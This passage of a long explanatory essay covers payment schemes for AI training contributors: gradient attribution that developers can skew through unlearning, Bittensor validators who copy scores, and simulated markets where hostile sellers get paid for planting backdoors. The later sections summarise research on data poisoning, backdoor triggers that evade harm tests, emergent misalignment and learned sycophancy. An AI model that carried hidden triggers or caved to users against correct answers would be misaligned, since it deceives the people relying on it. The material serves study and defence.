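Teutonic-I has less than an eighth as many weights as Covenant-72B, but it averaged 62.3% over 11 tests against 57.6%, and scored 75.3 on MMLU against 67.1. dendriteholdings does not identify the 12 datasets behind the contest or report any check for test questions in the training data, so part of the lead could come from training on the answers. The selection process raises a related doubt, because the organisers consider the 191st king the best model even though 12 more challengers won after it. Each of those later winners beat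 its predecessor on the contest's own text, but none was better by the standard the organisers used to choose the final model.

### Numerai's stakes

Numerai, an American hedge fund, pays outsiders for the output of finished models and lets them keep the models. It gives participants disguised financial data, and they send back predictions about which stocks will do better than others. To earn money, they have to stake the fund's own token, NMR, on their predictions. Good predictions increase the stake, and bad ones destroy part of it. Numerai combines the staked predictions into a single forecast, giving more weight to those with larger stakes.

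Numerai bases part of the payment on a prediction's accuracy and part on its meta model contribution, meaning what it adds to the combined forecast. To calculate this contribution, the fund removes from each prediction whatever the combined forecast already contains and scores the rest against the market's actual results.

Suppose the combined forecast for four stocks is (+1, +1, −1, −1) and a newcomer predicts (+1, −1, +1, −1). The stocks then move by (+2, 0, 0, −2). Multiplying each prediction by the result and averaging gives both forecasts a score of 1. The newcomer's forecast is uncorrelated with the combined one, so its contribution is the full 1, and the two forecasts added together match the result exactly. Somebody who submitted the combined forecast itself would also score 1 but would have a contribution of 0.

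Gauntlet scores each update separately, so two participants who discover the same thing both get full credit. Numerai's contribution score rewards participants for being right where the others are wrong. A hospital that recognised rare illnesses better than its peers lost money when paid for agreement, but it would earn more than any of them under a score like Numerai's. Numerai can pay this way because market results eventually show who was right, and no participant controls those results. In medicine or language, a payer would have to find an answer that participants don't control.

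The stake discourages participants from using false names. Without one, a participant could register a hundred accounts, submit random predictions from each and collect on the lucky ones. With stakes, the unlucky accounts lose about as much as the lucky ones gain. Dividing one stake among several accounts with the same prediction doesn't change the total gain or loss, because both are proportional to the stake. Participants also don't see one another's predictions, which makes copying difficult.

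This protection has drawbacks for honest participants. Someone with a good model and little money can't earn much, however much the model adds, and the combined forecast will hardly use it. Markets are noisy, so even a useful model loses part of its stake in some rounds. A large staker's own prediction makes up much of the combined forecast, so less of that prediction counts as new as the stake grows.

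## When the party that measures or pays has an interest in the result

Numerai pays its participants according to stock prices, which it cannot set. In most other schemes, the score comes from a person or company whose income depends on it.

The *payer* funds the contributors' rewards. It gains from low scores if it keeps whatever the contributors don't receive. If it pays out a fixed sum regardless of scores, it gains only by steering money towards contributors it owns. The *evaluator* scores the contributions, as Bittensor's validators do. It may own some of the contributors it scores. Even if it doesn't, it can save money by scoring carelessly, because testing models takes computing power. The *attributor* traces a model's output back to training examples. It normally lives on fees, so if the developer chooses and pays it, it has a financial interest in using a method that finds little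 to pay contributors for.

Diehl and Wilson showed that a biased valuator can pick a utility function that benefits the contributor it favours. Payments can also drift towards the payer's interest even when everyone has agreed on a method and follows it.

### How a better fit can lower an author's pay

Keating and colleagues, at Dartmouth College, studied this conflict of interest in a scheme that splits the payment for each output among the top-ranked training examples and lets the developer keep the share for its own or free material. They ranked the examples with TRAK and LoGra, the attribution methods used in earlier research on paying authors.

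Like the single-run method of Wang and colleagues, both methods match gradients, but they compare each training example with the generated text instead of a test text. A full gradient has one number for each model weight, so both methods first compress it into a much shorter list.

The match depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. A passage's gradient is long when the model predicts the passage badly, because there is a lot to correct, and nearly zero when the model predicts it almost perfectly. In simplified form,

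score = similarity in direction × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next character of the passage. Suppose an author's passage has a similarity of 0.8 to some generated text, a copyright-free passage has a similarity of 0.4, and the model starts with p = 0.5 on both. The developer then trains further on the author's passage, raising p to 0.9. It can also make the model *unlearn* the free passage, by moving the weights in the direction that increases the loss, until p is 0.2.

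| | Author's score | Free passage's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| After more training on the author | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| After also unlearning the free passage | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

The author's passage is still twice as similar to the output as the free one, but it now ranks below it. The developer owes the author less after training more on the author's work.

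### The Dartmouth experiment

Keating and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a small language model with about 11 million weights, on the 20 most downloaded copyright-free books from Project Gutenberg. They treated five books as free to the developer and the other fifteen as the work of authors entitled to payment, and repeated the test with five different ways of dividing the books. They gave each version of the model 200 prompts, ten from each book, let it continue each one, and calculated payments at five points in each continuation.

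The rules of the test favoured the attributor. It received authentic copies of the books and the model that had produced the text, and it chose its own method. The developer did not know the method, could not query it and never saw a score. It could only train the model further (*fine-tuning*) after the main run, either on the fifteen paid books alone or on those books while unlearning the five free ones. The second option had a mild and a strong version, set by a cap on the size of the unlearning step.

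To check that the model still drew on the authors, Keating and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which of the twenty books each continuation sounded like. They also measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly in passages from the paid books that it had not trained on. (A token in this model is a single character.)

| | Next-token accuracy on authors' text | Judge names the right book | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra |
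|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.681 | 0.674 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.605 | 0.824 | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| With mild unlearning | 0.580 | 0.792 | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| With strong unlearning | 0.484 | 0.821 | $0.26 | $0.60 |

Under TRAK, the strong recipe cut the authors' combined pay by 62.5%, and the worst-hit author lost 88.6%. Under LoGra, the losses were 16.7% and 43.4%. Separately, Keating and colleagues trained the model on only the *Star Wars* screenplay and *Romeo and Juliet*, then targeted the screenplay with the recipe. For a generated passage about Luke and the Death Star, George Lucas's share under TRAK fell from 45 cents to 10 cents, and the credit shifted to Shakespeare, whose work is free to use.

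Keating and colleagues conclude that the developer extracts more value from the authors while paying them less. The judge's verdicts support this, but the accuracy figures do not. A model that predicts fewer than half of the next characters correctly, down from two thirds, has become worse at the authors' prose. If a company set aside 10 cents of every dollar of revenue for such payments, the strong recipe would save it 4.6 cents per dollar of revenue under TRAK and 1.2 cents under LoGra. Hardly any company would accept so large a loss of quality for those savings. Under LoGra, going from mild to strong unlearning saves one more cent per dollar of payments and lowers accuracy by almost ten points.

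Keating and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model overfitted, meaning that it memorised the training passages and got worse at new ones. That would also explain the judge's verdicts, since a model that has memorised a book will produce recognisable phrases from it. Memorising the training passages also shortens their gradients, which the attributor compares. If pay falls only when the model overfits, a developer who wants a good model cannot exploit the effect very far, but the developer has more room to do so if a large model can fit its training text closely and still improve on new text, as some do. An experiment with an 11-million-weight model and twenty books cannot settle this, and Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They also stress that they do not claim every attribution-based scheme has this flaw.

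The recipes also differ in how easily a developer could justify them. Keating and colleagues argue that both are normal engineering, so a developer could plausibly deny any wish to cut pay. That is convincing for fine-tuning, which companies do all the time, but fine-tuning alone saved only 7 cents per dollar under TRAK and 5 under LoGra. Most of the TRAK saving came from unlearning public-domain classics such as *Middlemarch*, and a developer would find that harder to explain to an auditor.

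Other work had shown that whoever trains the model can change the scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) showed this for a family of gradient-based scores, and proved that some training examples keep the same score no matter which model that party trains. Which examples these are depends on the data, so only the people who happen to own them are protected. According to Keating and colleagues, that attack worked on simple classifiers and relied on full knowledge of the scoring method, which the developer in their own work lacked.

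Authors can push gradient length the other way by supplying material that the model predicts badly. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) tested this and a more elaborate attack on a developer who paid only for correct predictions. An attacker who supplied just under 1% of the training data raised its share of the payments from 0.5% to 2.7% using badly predicted examples, and to 3.8% using the elaborate attack. In another setting, the elaborate attack raised the share from 0.9% to 7.5%. Paying by gradient length therefore gives the developer a reason to fit the authors' work too closely and authors a reason to submit work that is hard to fit.

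### Validators who score and earn

The risk in Bittensor comes from validators, who score miners and may own some of them, rather than from a payer who saves money when a miner gets a low score. The network's founders recognised this early. In *BitTensor* (2021), Rao, Steeves and colleagues noted that nobody can audit the scores, so most participants would choose whatever scores raised their own rank. A year later, in *Incentivizing Intelligence*, Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues described validators who estimated each participant's Shapley value. A validator can still report a different number, because Shapley's axioms constrain only the calculation.

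Bittensor's answer is a rule called Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets it out, and it works as follows:

1. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners.
2. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake would support, meaning that they gave that score or a higher one. This is a median weighted by stake.
3. The network cuts every higher score down to that level, which Bittensor calls clipping.
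4. It multiplies the clipped scores by the validators' stakes and adds them up for each miner. A miner's share of the total is its share of the miners' tokens.
5. It then pays the validators. Each validator holds a *bond* in each miner, equal to its part of the stake-weighted score that the miner received, and earns that fraction of the miner's share. Each round, the new bond counts for 10% and the old one for 90%, so a sudden change of scores pays off slowly.

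Suppose there are two miners, and honest validators give the good one 0.8 and the poor one 0.2. A dishonest validator owns the poor miner and gives it a score of 1. The table shows the payments after the bonds settle, assuming the network also applies full clipping to the bonds.

| | Cheat holds 25% of stake | Cheat holds 60% of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Good miner's share of miners' pay | 75% | 0% |
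| Poor miner's share of miners' pay | 25% | 100% |
| Honest validators' share of validators' pay | 94% | 12% |
| Cheat's share of validators' pay | 6% | 88% |

A cheating validator with a quarter of the stake raises its miner's share from 20% to 25%, compared with 40% under a plain weighted average. Its own pay falls from 25% to 6%, so it loses overall. If it holds 60% of the stake, the same calculation leaves the good miner with no pay, and the honest validators lose most of their income.

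The rule therefore depends entirely on honest participants holding a majority of the tokens. In a short simulation of an earlier version by Rao and colleagues, an honest group starts with 51% of the stake and a dishonest group with 49%. After 100 rounds the dishonest group has about 0.01%. Nothing in the code identifies which group is honest, so a dishonest group that started with 51% would have reduced the honest group's share just as fast.

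Holding a majority of the stake also doesn't fully protect honest participants when scores are noisy. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants in which an honest group of validators and miners held 60% of the stake. When honest validators' scores all agreed, the group kept its 60% as long as its miners produced 60% of the value. When scores typically varied by 40% from one validator to the next, its miners had to produce 73% of the value for the group to keep its share, because false scores are harder to tell apart from ordinary disagreement.

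The threshold of one half is a setting. According to Bittensor, only the network's central governance can change it.

### Copying the scores of others

Clipping discourages validators from inflating scores, but it does not make them do the testing. Validators publish their scores on the ledger and earn most when those scores match the consensus, so a validator can skip the testing and submit the scores it expects from the others.

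Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes test two equally good miners and, because of measurement error, give them scores of (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). A fourth validator with the same stake copies the median of the published scores, (0.5, 0.5). The network clips the scores of the two honest validators that differ from the median, and they each earn 23.7% of the validators' pay. The copier spends nothing on testing but earns 26.3%, the same as the honest validator that happened to match the median and more than the honest average of 24.6%.

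Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, an official guide, confirms that many large copiers used this strategy and earned more per token than any single honest validator. It also warns that, in the worst case, most validators would copy and only a handful would evaluate. The network's dozens of validators would then provide only a few independent opinions, and clipping against the median would protect whatever scores those few had given.

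Bittensor's main defence is *commit-reveal*, in which validators submit encrypted scores that the network opens only after a set delay, so a copier has to use old ones. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by the network's own foundation, Opentensor, simulated the effect with historical data from 30 subnets. The copier held 5% of the stake in each subnet and always submitted the last published consensus. With delays of up to 22.8 hours, its earnings per token fell below the median validator's in 20 subnets and stayed higher in the other ten.

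Copying still paid in those 20 subnets. Token holders called *delegators* can lend their stake to validators, who keep 18% of what the delegators earn. A copier that gave up and became a delegator would therefore get 82% of an honest validator's return. The copier's return stayed above that level in all 30 subnets, so the paper predicts that copiers will stay.

Hiding scores also doesn't stop copying if the scores barely change. If last week's best miner is still the best today, copiers get accurate information however long the delay. The official guide advises subnet owners to design tasks that demand constant improvement, so careful evaluation pays least in subnets where the ranking has settled, even though that ranking may be correct. Longer delays also make good new miners wait longer for recognition, and they may lose their place in the subnet before they get it.

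The defences against copying have grown since that simulation. A new version of the concealment dates from December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. *BT Consensus based Weights* studies another defence, a penalty on copiers called liquid alpha, and finds that it has limits too. TrustedStake, a firm that places customers' tokens with validators, says that copying now brings a negligible advantage, according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. The firm sells access to validators that it certifies as honest, so it has a reason to tell customers that they lose nothing by choosing those validators.

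### What the ledger shows

Lui and Sun checked how the rule worked in practice, using 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering 121,567 wallets between 20 March 2023 and 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held the 51% of stake needed to outvote everyone else. Some of that stake belongs to delegators, and the validator votes with it until they move it elsewhere.

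Lui and Sun then calculated correlations within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated. For validators, stake and reward correlated at about 0.80 to 0.95. For miners, reward correlated with a performance measure called trust at only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards stake far more than quality.

The figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. A validator's pay is proportional to its stake by design, so a high correlation there is weak evidence about whether validators judge well. Trust, for a miner, is the fraction of its score that survives clipping. A mediocre miner that every validator rates equally low has perfect trust and a small reward, so trust and reward could be nearly unrelated even if the network paid strictly for quality. The correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 between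 miners' own stake and their rewards looks more damaging, because stake plays no part in a miner's score, but it may arise because miners receive their earnings as stake. The concentration is the strongest finding, since Yuma Consensus fails if the few wallets at the top collude.

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's voting power at that of the wallet at the 88th percentile. Applied to historical records, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from between 1% and 2% to about 20%. But those records show how holders behaved without a cap. Because the network cannot identify a wallet's owner, a holder with ten times the permitted stake could spread it over ten wallets and vote as before.

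Lui and Sun's data end where they do because Bittensor changed its rules on 13 February 2025. Before then, the 64 largest validators decided how many new tokens each subnet received. Since then, a subnet's share has depended on how much holders stake in it by buying its own token. Bittensor has also introduced a third version of Yuma Consensus, which changes how bonds work and which its *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes as fairer to validators. The correlations describe the older system, and Lui and Sun call for a new study.

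### The Covenant dispute

The February 2025 change became part of a dispute over who controls the payments. Covenant AI ran three Bittensor subnets until its founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April 2026 that the company was leaving. The Block reported that Dare accused Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to the subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete without any process, and selling tokens in large, visible amounts during disagreements to put pressure on the company. Dare also said that Steeves effectively controls the three people who approve changes to the network's software, and called the arrangement "decentralization theatre".

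Steeves answered the next day. According to The Block, he said that he cannot suspend payments. He said he had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for participants. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said that he had briefly removed Dare's ability to delete critical posts and then restored it, and that Dare had closed the channels himself. He did not respond to the claim about the three-person group.

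The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. Under the new rules, anyone who sells a subnet's token reduces that subnet's income, and Steeves acknowledges that his sales had this effect. He describes them as an ordinary holder's right, while Dare describes them as a punishment. Steeves's denial that he can suspend payments may be true and still not answer the complaint, because a large holder can cut a subnet's income by selling. The size of the sales is also disputed. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* quotes a supporter of Steeves, the owner of another subnet, who puts them at roughly 5% of Steeves's holdings.

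There is less evidence about who controls the software. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* repeats a claim by the website Tao Papers that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. The site appeared on the day Dare left, which is a good reason to have someone else check its analysis.

Dare also had money at stake. According to TAO Daily, within hours of the announcement he sold subnet tokens worth roughly $10 million, or about 37,000 TAO, the network's main token. TAO's price fell 15% in two hours, and people who had bought into Covenant's subnets lost more. Many in the community agreed that he had a point about governance but still saw his exit as a way of cashing out.

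Steeves responded with a plan to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens that its owner locks up for a long period, so that investors can see in advance when an owner is preparing to sell. TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction* reported a formal proposal three days after Dare's sale. The proposal would make an exit like Dare's harder, but it would not limit large holders who sell a subnet's tokens or the people who approve upgrades, whose powers Dare had complained about.

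### Remedies

An independent attributor protects authors from the crudest cheating, such as relabelling the books or handing over a decoy model. In the Dartmouth experiment, however, independence did not stop the developer from lowering the authors' pay, because the developer still controlled the model being measured. An attributor would also need the right to inspect the training records, which would show an unlearning run but not the motive for it.

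Fixing the rules in advance would not have helped the authors either, since the attack worked without any change of method. It matters more that the payer's bill not depend on anything the payer controls. The developer in the experiment gained because it kept the money assigned to free material. If it instead owed the authors a fixed 72 cents and used the scores only to divide that sum among them, shifting credit to Shakespeare would save it nothing. Manipulating the scores could still hurt particular authors. Under TRAK, the worst-hit author's share of the authors' money would have fallen from about 18% to about 5%, which could benefit a developer that owned a rival author's catalogue. A fixed fee per work, like the prices that Naggita and LaChance recommend for data, removes that possibility too, but it pays a widely used author no more than an ignored one.

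Using several evaluators helps only if they work independently. If three of five validators copy a fourth, there are only two opinions, and the copied one always wins. One holder who owns most of the stake behind the validators can also decide the result. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* suggests peer prediction for tasks whose true quality nobody can observe, although that can penalise a validator for being right when the others are wrong.

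The working paper also suggests occasional audits, in which the network slips in miners' outputs whose quality it already knows. If an audit takes place with probability q and skipping the work saves a validator an amount m each round, the penalty for failing has to exceed

m / q

With an audit every twentieth round, the penalty must be more than 20 times what a validator saves by cheating. Audits this rare cost little, but the network must hold a deposit large enough to cover the penalty. It must also hide the other validators' answers until the deadline, or a copier will pass the audit too. Whoever chooses the test cases must keep them secret, and could leak the answers to a friend. Opentensor left the design of such tests to future work.

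A public ledger makes other kinds of audit easier. Outsiders used Bittensor's ledger to measure how few wallets control each subnet and to trace Dare's sale within hours, whereas an author whose pay shrinks after a developer's private fine-tuning run has no public record to check. Copying was easy because everything was published immediately, so evaluators' scores need to stay secret until all evaluators have committed theirs, and then be published.

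## What payment rules do to the safety of the model

Even independent, careful and honest evaluators can pay for the wrong thing if their test covers only part of what matters. Most of the rules described so far score a model by its accuracy or its loss. A model can do well on both and still give dangerous advice or contain a backdoor. These rules therefore don't pay contributors more for making a model safer or less for making it more dangerous.

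### Adding harm to the score

Some contributors only prevent harm. Filterers remove dangerous material from the training data, *red-teamers* try to provoke harmful answers so that the developers can fix the cause, and others write *refusal data*, examples in which the model turns down a harmful request. If the utility function is accuracy and this work doesn't change it, these contributors are null players and the Shapley value gives them nothing. Their pay can be negative if their work lowers accuracy, for instance when a filterer removes text that would have helped on the test.

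Linearity offers a repair. It makes values additive across different objectives, as *Geometric Data Valuation via Leverage Scores* (2025) notes, so a payer can value harm separately and subtract it:

pay = accuracy value − w × harm value

The payer might measure harm as the percentage of dangerous requests that the model answers. The weight w is how many points of accuracy the payer would give up to avoid one point of harm. Suppose a supplier's data adds 6 points of accuracy and 2 of harm. The data is worth 6 − 2w, which is 4 when w is 1 and −2 when w is 4.

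The supplier earns money at any weight below 3 and owes money at any weight above it, and the axioms don't determine which weight to use. Diehl and Wilson found the same freedom in choosing the penalty for false alarms. A payer who wants to favour or exclude this supplier can pick a defensible weight that does so. The payer would also have difficulty collecting the 2 points the supplier owes, because a stranger on the internet won't send money back. If the payer rounds negative values up to zero, people can submit doubtful data without risk.

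A harm term also counts only the harm that its test detects. Suppose the supplier's data adds 6 points of accuracy and plants a backdoor, and the payer tries 10,000 dangerous requests, none of which contains the trigger. The measured harm is 0, so the rule values the data at 6 points whatever weight it gives to harm. Testing more random requests hardly helps, because a trigger made of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of a trillion combinations. Raising the weight lowers the payment for data whose harm is detected but not for data whose harm is hidden, so a saboteur has more reason to hide it.

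### Backdoors that earn money

Song and colleagues simulated a market to see who gets paid when some sellers plant backdoors. Nobody yet runs a market for model updates at scale, so simulation is the best available evidence. Ten sellers send updates to a broker, who accepts or rejects each one on a buyer's behalf and pays for those it accepts. Three of the sellers are hostile and poison only half of their data, so that their updates still look useful. The buyer's own data is well matched to the task and equal to a tenth of all the training data, which is a generous assumption.

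They tested plain averaging and eleven other rules for combining updates, all eleven designed to resist bad updates. The five datasets were photos of objects, handwritten characters, hospital discharge records, shopping records and short questions. Six of the eleven rules never reject a seller and only trim or reweight what sellers send, so a market that pays on acceptance pays every seller, as it does under plain averaging. The table shows results for the photos, averaged over five runs. It omits Bulyan, which had too few usable rounds on three of the datasets.

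| Rule | Basis for accepting an update | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Payment rate, honest sellers | Payment rate, hostile sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Accepts all | 46.3% | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| FLTrust | Similarity to the buyer's own gradient | 48.4% | 79.8% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSight | Groups of similar updates | 46.9% | 78.9% | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| MartFL | Groups of similar updates | 46.9% | 74.9% | 62.5% | 42.3% |
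| Multi-Krum | Distance from the other updates | 19.1% | 90.7% | 17.7% | 58.6% |

FLTrust produced the most accurate model and paid almost every hostile seller. MartFL paid hostile sellers less often, but it rejected honest ones more than a third of the time, and the backdoor still worked. Multi-Krum's rates imply that it paid about three sellers per round, of whom 1.8 on average were hostile. On the hospital records, MartFL paid hostile sellers more often than honest ones, 57.2% against 52.5%.

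Apart from Multi-Krum's 19.1%, a reader could not detect a backdoor from the accuracy figures in the table. On the handwritten characters, the model trained with plain averaging was 89.0% accurate, even though its backdoor worked every time.

Multi-Krum did better on the characters and the hospital records, where it paid no hostile sellers and held the backdoor's success rate to 5.3% and 0.4%, respectively. But it paid honest sellers in only 43% of cases, and on the hospital records it lost 12 points of accuracy compared with plain averaging.

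Song and colleagues stress that with ten sellers and the photos, no rule kept payments to hostile sellers to 20% or less while holding accuracy at 40% or more. In their larger test, with 100 sellers, MartFL met both targets. It paid hostile sellers 12% of the time at an accuracy of 44.5%, though the backdoor still worked a third of the time. Song and colleagues point out that the number of hostile sellers paid per round rose from about 1.3 to 3.6. But the number of honest sellers paid rose from about 4.5 to 56, so the hostile share of payments fell from 22% to 6%.

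Calculating each seller's value didn't separate hostile sellers from honest ones either. With MartFL as the filter, hostile sellers made up 30% of the market but received 49% of the positive Shapley value among accepted sellers. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values also gave them a share comparable to the honest sellers'. Much of this is probably because the calculation uses the buyer's ordinary data, which doesn't contain the trigger.

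Another experiment paid sellers in proportion to the trust weight that FLTrust gave them. Hostile sellers earned 24.6% of the money, slightly less than their share of the market. Adding a minimum weight for acceptance did not help. With the minimum at 0, the rule accepted every hostile seller. At 0.1 or higher, it accepted no honest seller and the model learned nothing. Song and colleagues conclude that no minimum works, but they tried none between 0 and 0.1, where a workable one would have to be.

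### False sellers and a dishonest buyer

MartFL identifies a main group of similar updates, so sellers who work together can form one. When one hostile operator posed as several sellers and imitated the typical honest update, MartFL accepted 80% of its submissions. It accepted 98% when the operator had perfect knowledge of the honest updates. A cluster of hostile updates also shifts the centre of the group towards itself, which pushes honest sellers with unusual data out of the group.

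A hostile seller can also work alone, learning from its own payments which updates are accepted. Against MartFL, this took 11 to 20 rounds, after which about 60% of its updates were accepted. Song and colleagues estimate from two runs that the seller breaks even after about 31 rounds. Their calculation counts the income missed while learning as a loss twice, so a seller with no running costs would be ahead from its first accepted update. FLTrust accepted the same seller from the start.

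Buyers can cheat as well. FLTrust compares each update with a reference gradient that the buyer computes from its own private data. A buyer might distort this reference because it secretly owns one of the sellers and gets its money back, because rejecting sellers lowers the bill, or because rivals who earn nothing may leave the market. In the simulation, when a buyer distorted the reference to suit one seller, that seller was accepted every time, while the other sellers' acceptance rates fell to between 40% and 70%. When another buyer kept changing the reference, acceptance rates that had been close to 100% ranged from 27% to 100%. Tamper-proof hardware would not prevent this, because it would only guarantee that the calculation using the rigged reference was correct.

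MartFL resisted both tricks because it compares sellers with one another, but this also left it vulnerable to the operator with several names. Such rules need honest sellers to dominate, while rules like FLTrust need an honest buyer.

An honest buyer can still damage the model if its data is unrepresentative. When Song and colleagues gave the buyer heavily skewed data, the model's performance fell to the level of guessing in 7 of 10 runs. With well-matched data, this happened in none of five runs. Hospitals that want to buy updates are likely to have skewed data, since a hospital with representative data has less need for other people's.

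### Honest sellers who leave

A clinic may add random noise to its updates so that nobody can reconstruct a patient's record from them. The standard method is *differential privacy*, in which a smaller value of a setting called ε means more noise. At ε = 1, the strongest setting in the benchmark, FLTrust's acceptance rate for honest sellers fell from 99.7% to 51.0%, and MartFL's fell from 64.2% to 37.1%. The hostile sellers added no noise, and MartFL's acceptance rate for them rose from about 42% to 67%. A clinic that protects its patients this way therefore loses income and makes hostile sellers harder to spot.

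Sellers who earn nothing will eventually stop selling. Song and colleagues ran the market through five tasks in a row and had honest sellers quit after a set number of consecutive rounds without pay. Under MartFL, only hostile sellers remained at the end when honest sellers quit after two unpaid rounds. The market was 95% hostile when they quit after three, and 39% hostile when they quit after five, with five of the seven honest sellers still there. FLTrust lost almost no honest sellers, because it paid nearly everyone, including the hostile ones. These figures assume that hostile sellers never give up and that nobody new joins, so real markets might decline more slowly.

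Song and colleagues propose deposits that sellers lose if a later audit finds manipulation. The audit would have to allow for the privacy noise each seller declared, or it would punish the same clinics again. As with the audits of validators, the less often audits catch manipulation, the larger the deposit has to be, and honest sellers have to put it up too.

Lidin and colleagues, who designed Gauntlet, list two risks that remain after all its checks. The scoring may fail to detect malicious participants, and a damaging update may enter the average before its sender's rating falls. Gauntlet's rescaling of updates does not address the first risk. They avoided more elaborate defences because many slow training or need a lot of extra computation. They also assume that everyone trains on random samples of the same text, so that honest updates differ little in size. Contributors who bring their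 own data would break that assumption.

The same weakness affects decentralised reinforcement learning, where models learn from one another's rewarded answers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that when rewards check only the format and final result, honest participants' models can learn harmful content from the rest of an answer. The paper's filters stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long.

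### Tracing misbehaviour to training data

When a model misbehaves after training, a payer might try to trace the behaviour to particular contributions, then remove them or withhold payment. Researchers have tested this on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on harmful material about one narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterwards about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They used attribution to rank the examples by how much each had contributed to the misalignment, then checked the ranking by removing a fifth of the examples and retraining, twelve times for each way of choosing the fifth. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate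 of misaligned answers. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

The ranking therefore contains real information. Most work on attribution never establishes this because it doesn't involve retraining the model. But the ranking is a weak remedy, since a model that misbehaves 40% of the time is still unusable. Training on only 5% of the examples restored the full rate of misbehavior. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a penalty calculated on one model would be wrong for the next.

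Filtering worked better on an ordinary dataset with only a little toxic material. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (*Concept Influence*, 2026) trained a model on a public set of conversations between people and an assistant, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on the full set raised the model's score on following instructions from 38 to 67 and its harm score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 0.5 to 2.3. They also ranked the conversations by how strongly they activated an "evil" direction inside the model, and kept the 5% ranked safest. Training on those alone gave the same instruction score and a harm score of 0.8.

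Under the harm formula, the other 95% of the conversations added about 1.5 points of harm and no measurable skill. Whoever picked the 5% did the useful work, but a payment rule based on accuracy would pay that person nothing. The 5% result was the best of the settings that Kowal and colleagues tried, so the method might do less well on a new dataset. Their quick method took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for a standard one, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful training data and the misbehaviour concerned different subjects, as they do in emergent misalignment.

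Attribution also needs an example of the harm to start from. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid either 65 or 97 harmful conversations among more than 41,000 harmless ones. Tracing the model's long harmful answers back to the data worked badly, because most of the words in such answers are harmless and drown out the signal. They had to use a classifier and then human reviewers to find a few definitely harmful examples, then search for similar ones. This beat the best classifiers at detection by up to 7.5%. The method can find more examples of a known problem, but it has no example to start from when nobody has discovered a backdoor's trigger.

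Some harmful behaviour doesn't come from any particular examples in the training data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. One open model did this 12% of the time before training on preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better) and 32% of the time afterwards. Of the about 260,000 examples in that data, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 examples chosen by attribution had little effect.

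The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. On part of the data, a large model that often gives in to users had written all the preferred answers, and a small one that rarely does had written all the rejected ones. Training on that part produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the two models' roles reduced it to 0.6%. No charge for this could fairly be assigned to any individual example, and a rule that values examples one at a time would miss the person who paired the models.

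A payer could also charge contributors for harm that their material didn't cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found directions inside four models that control misaligned behaviour, then searched a million web pages for text that activates them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. A payer who charged for harm based on the search alone would therefore charge fiction writers for misalignment that their stories didn't reliably cause.

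Reinforcement learning makes the measurement still less reliable. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small model by giving extra reward to certain answers. In a closely matched setup, removing those answers and retraining cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing as many random answers changed nothing. But ranking training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, identified the right steps at more than four times the chance rate. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best attribution method. Scores for individual answers were also unstable. In one run, a method seemed to distinguish answers that caused the behaviour from those that didn't, but it performed close to chance on a fresh sample from the same model. The developer in the Dartmouth experiment changed gradient size by ordinary fine-tuning,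 so a harm charge based on it would be easy to shift.

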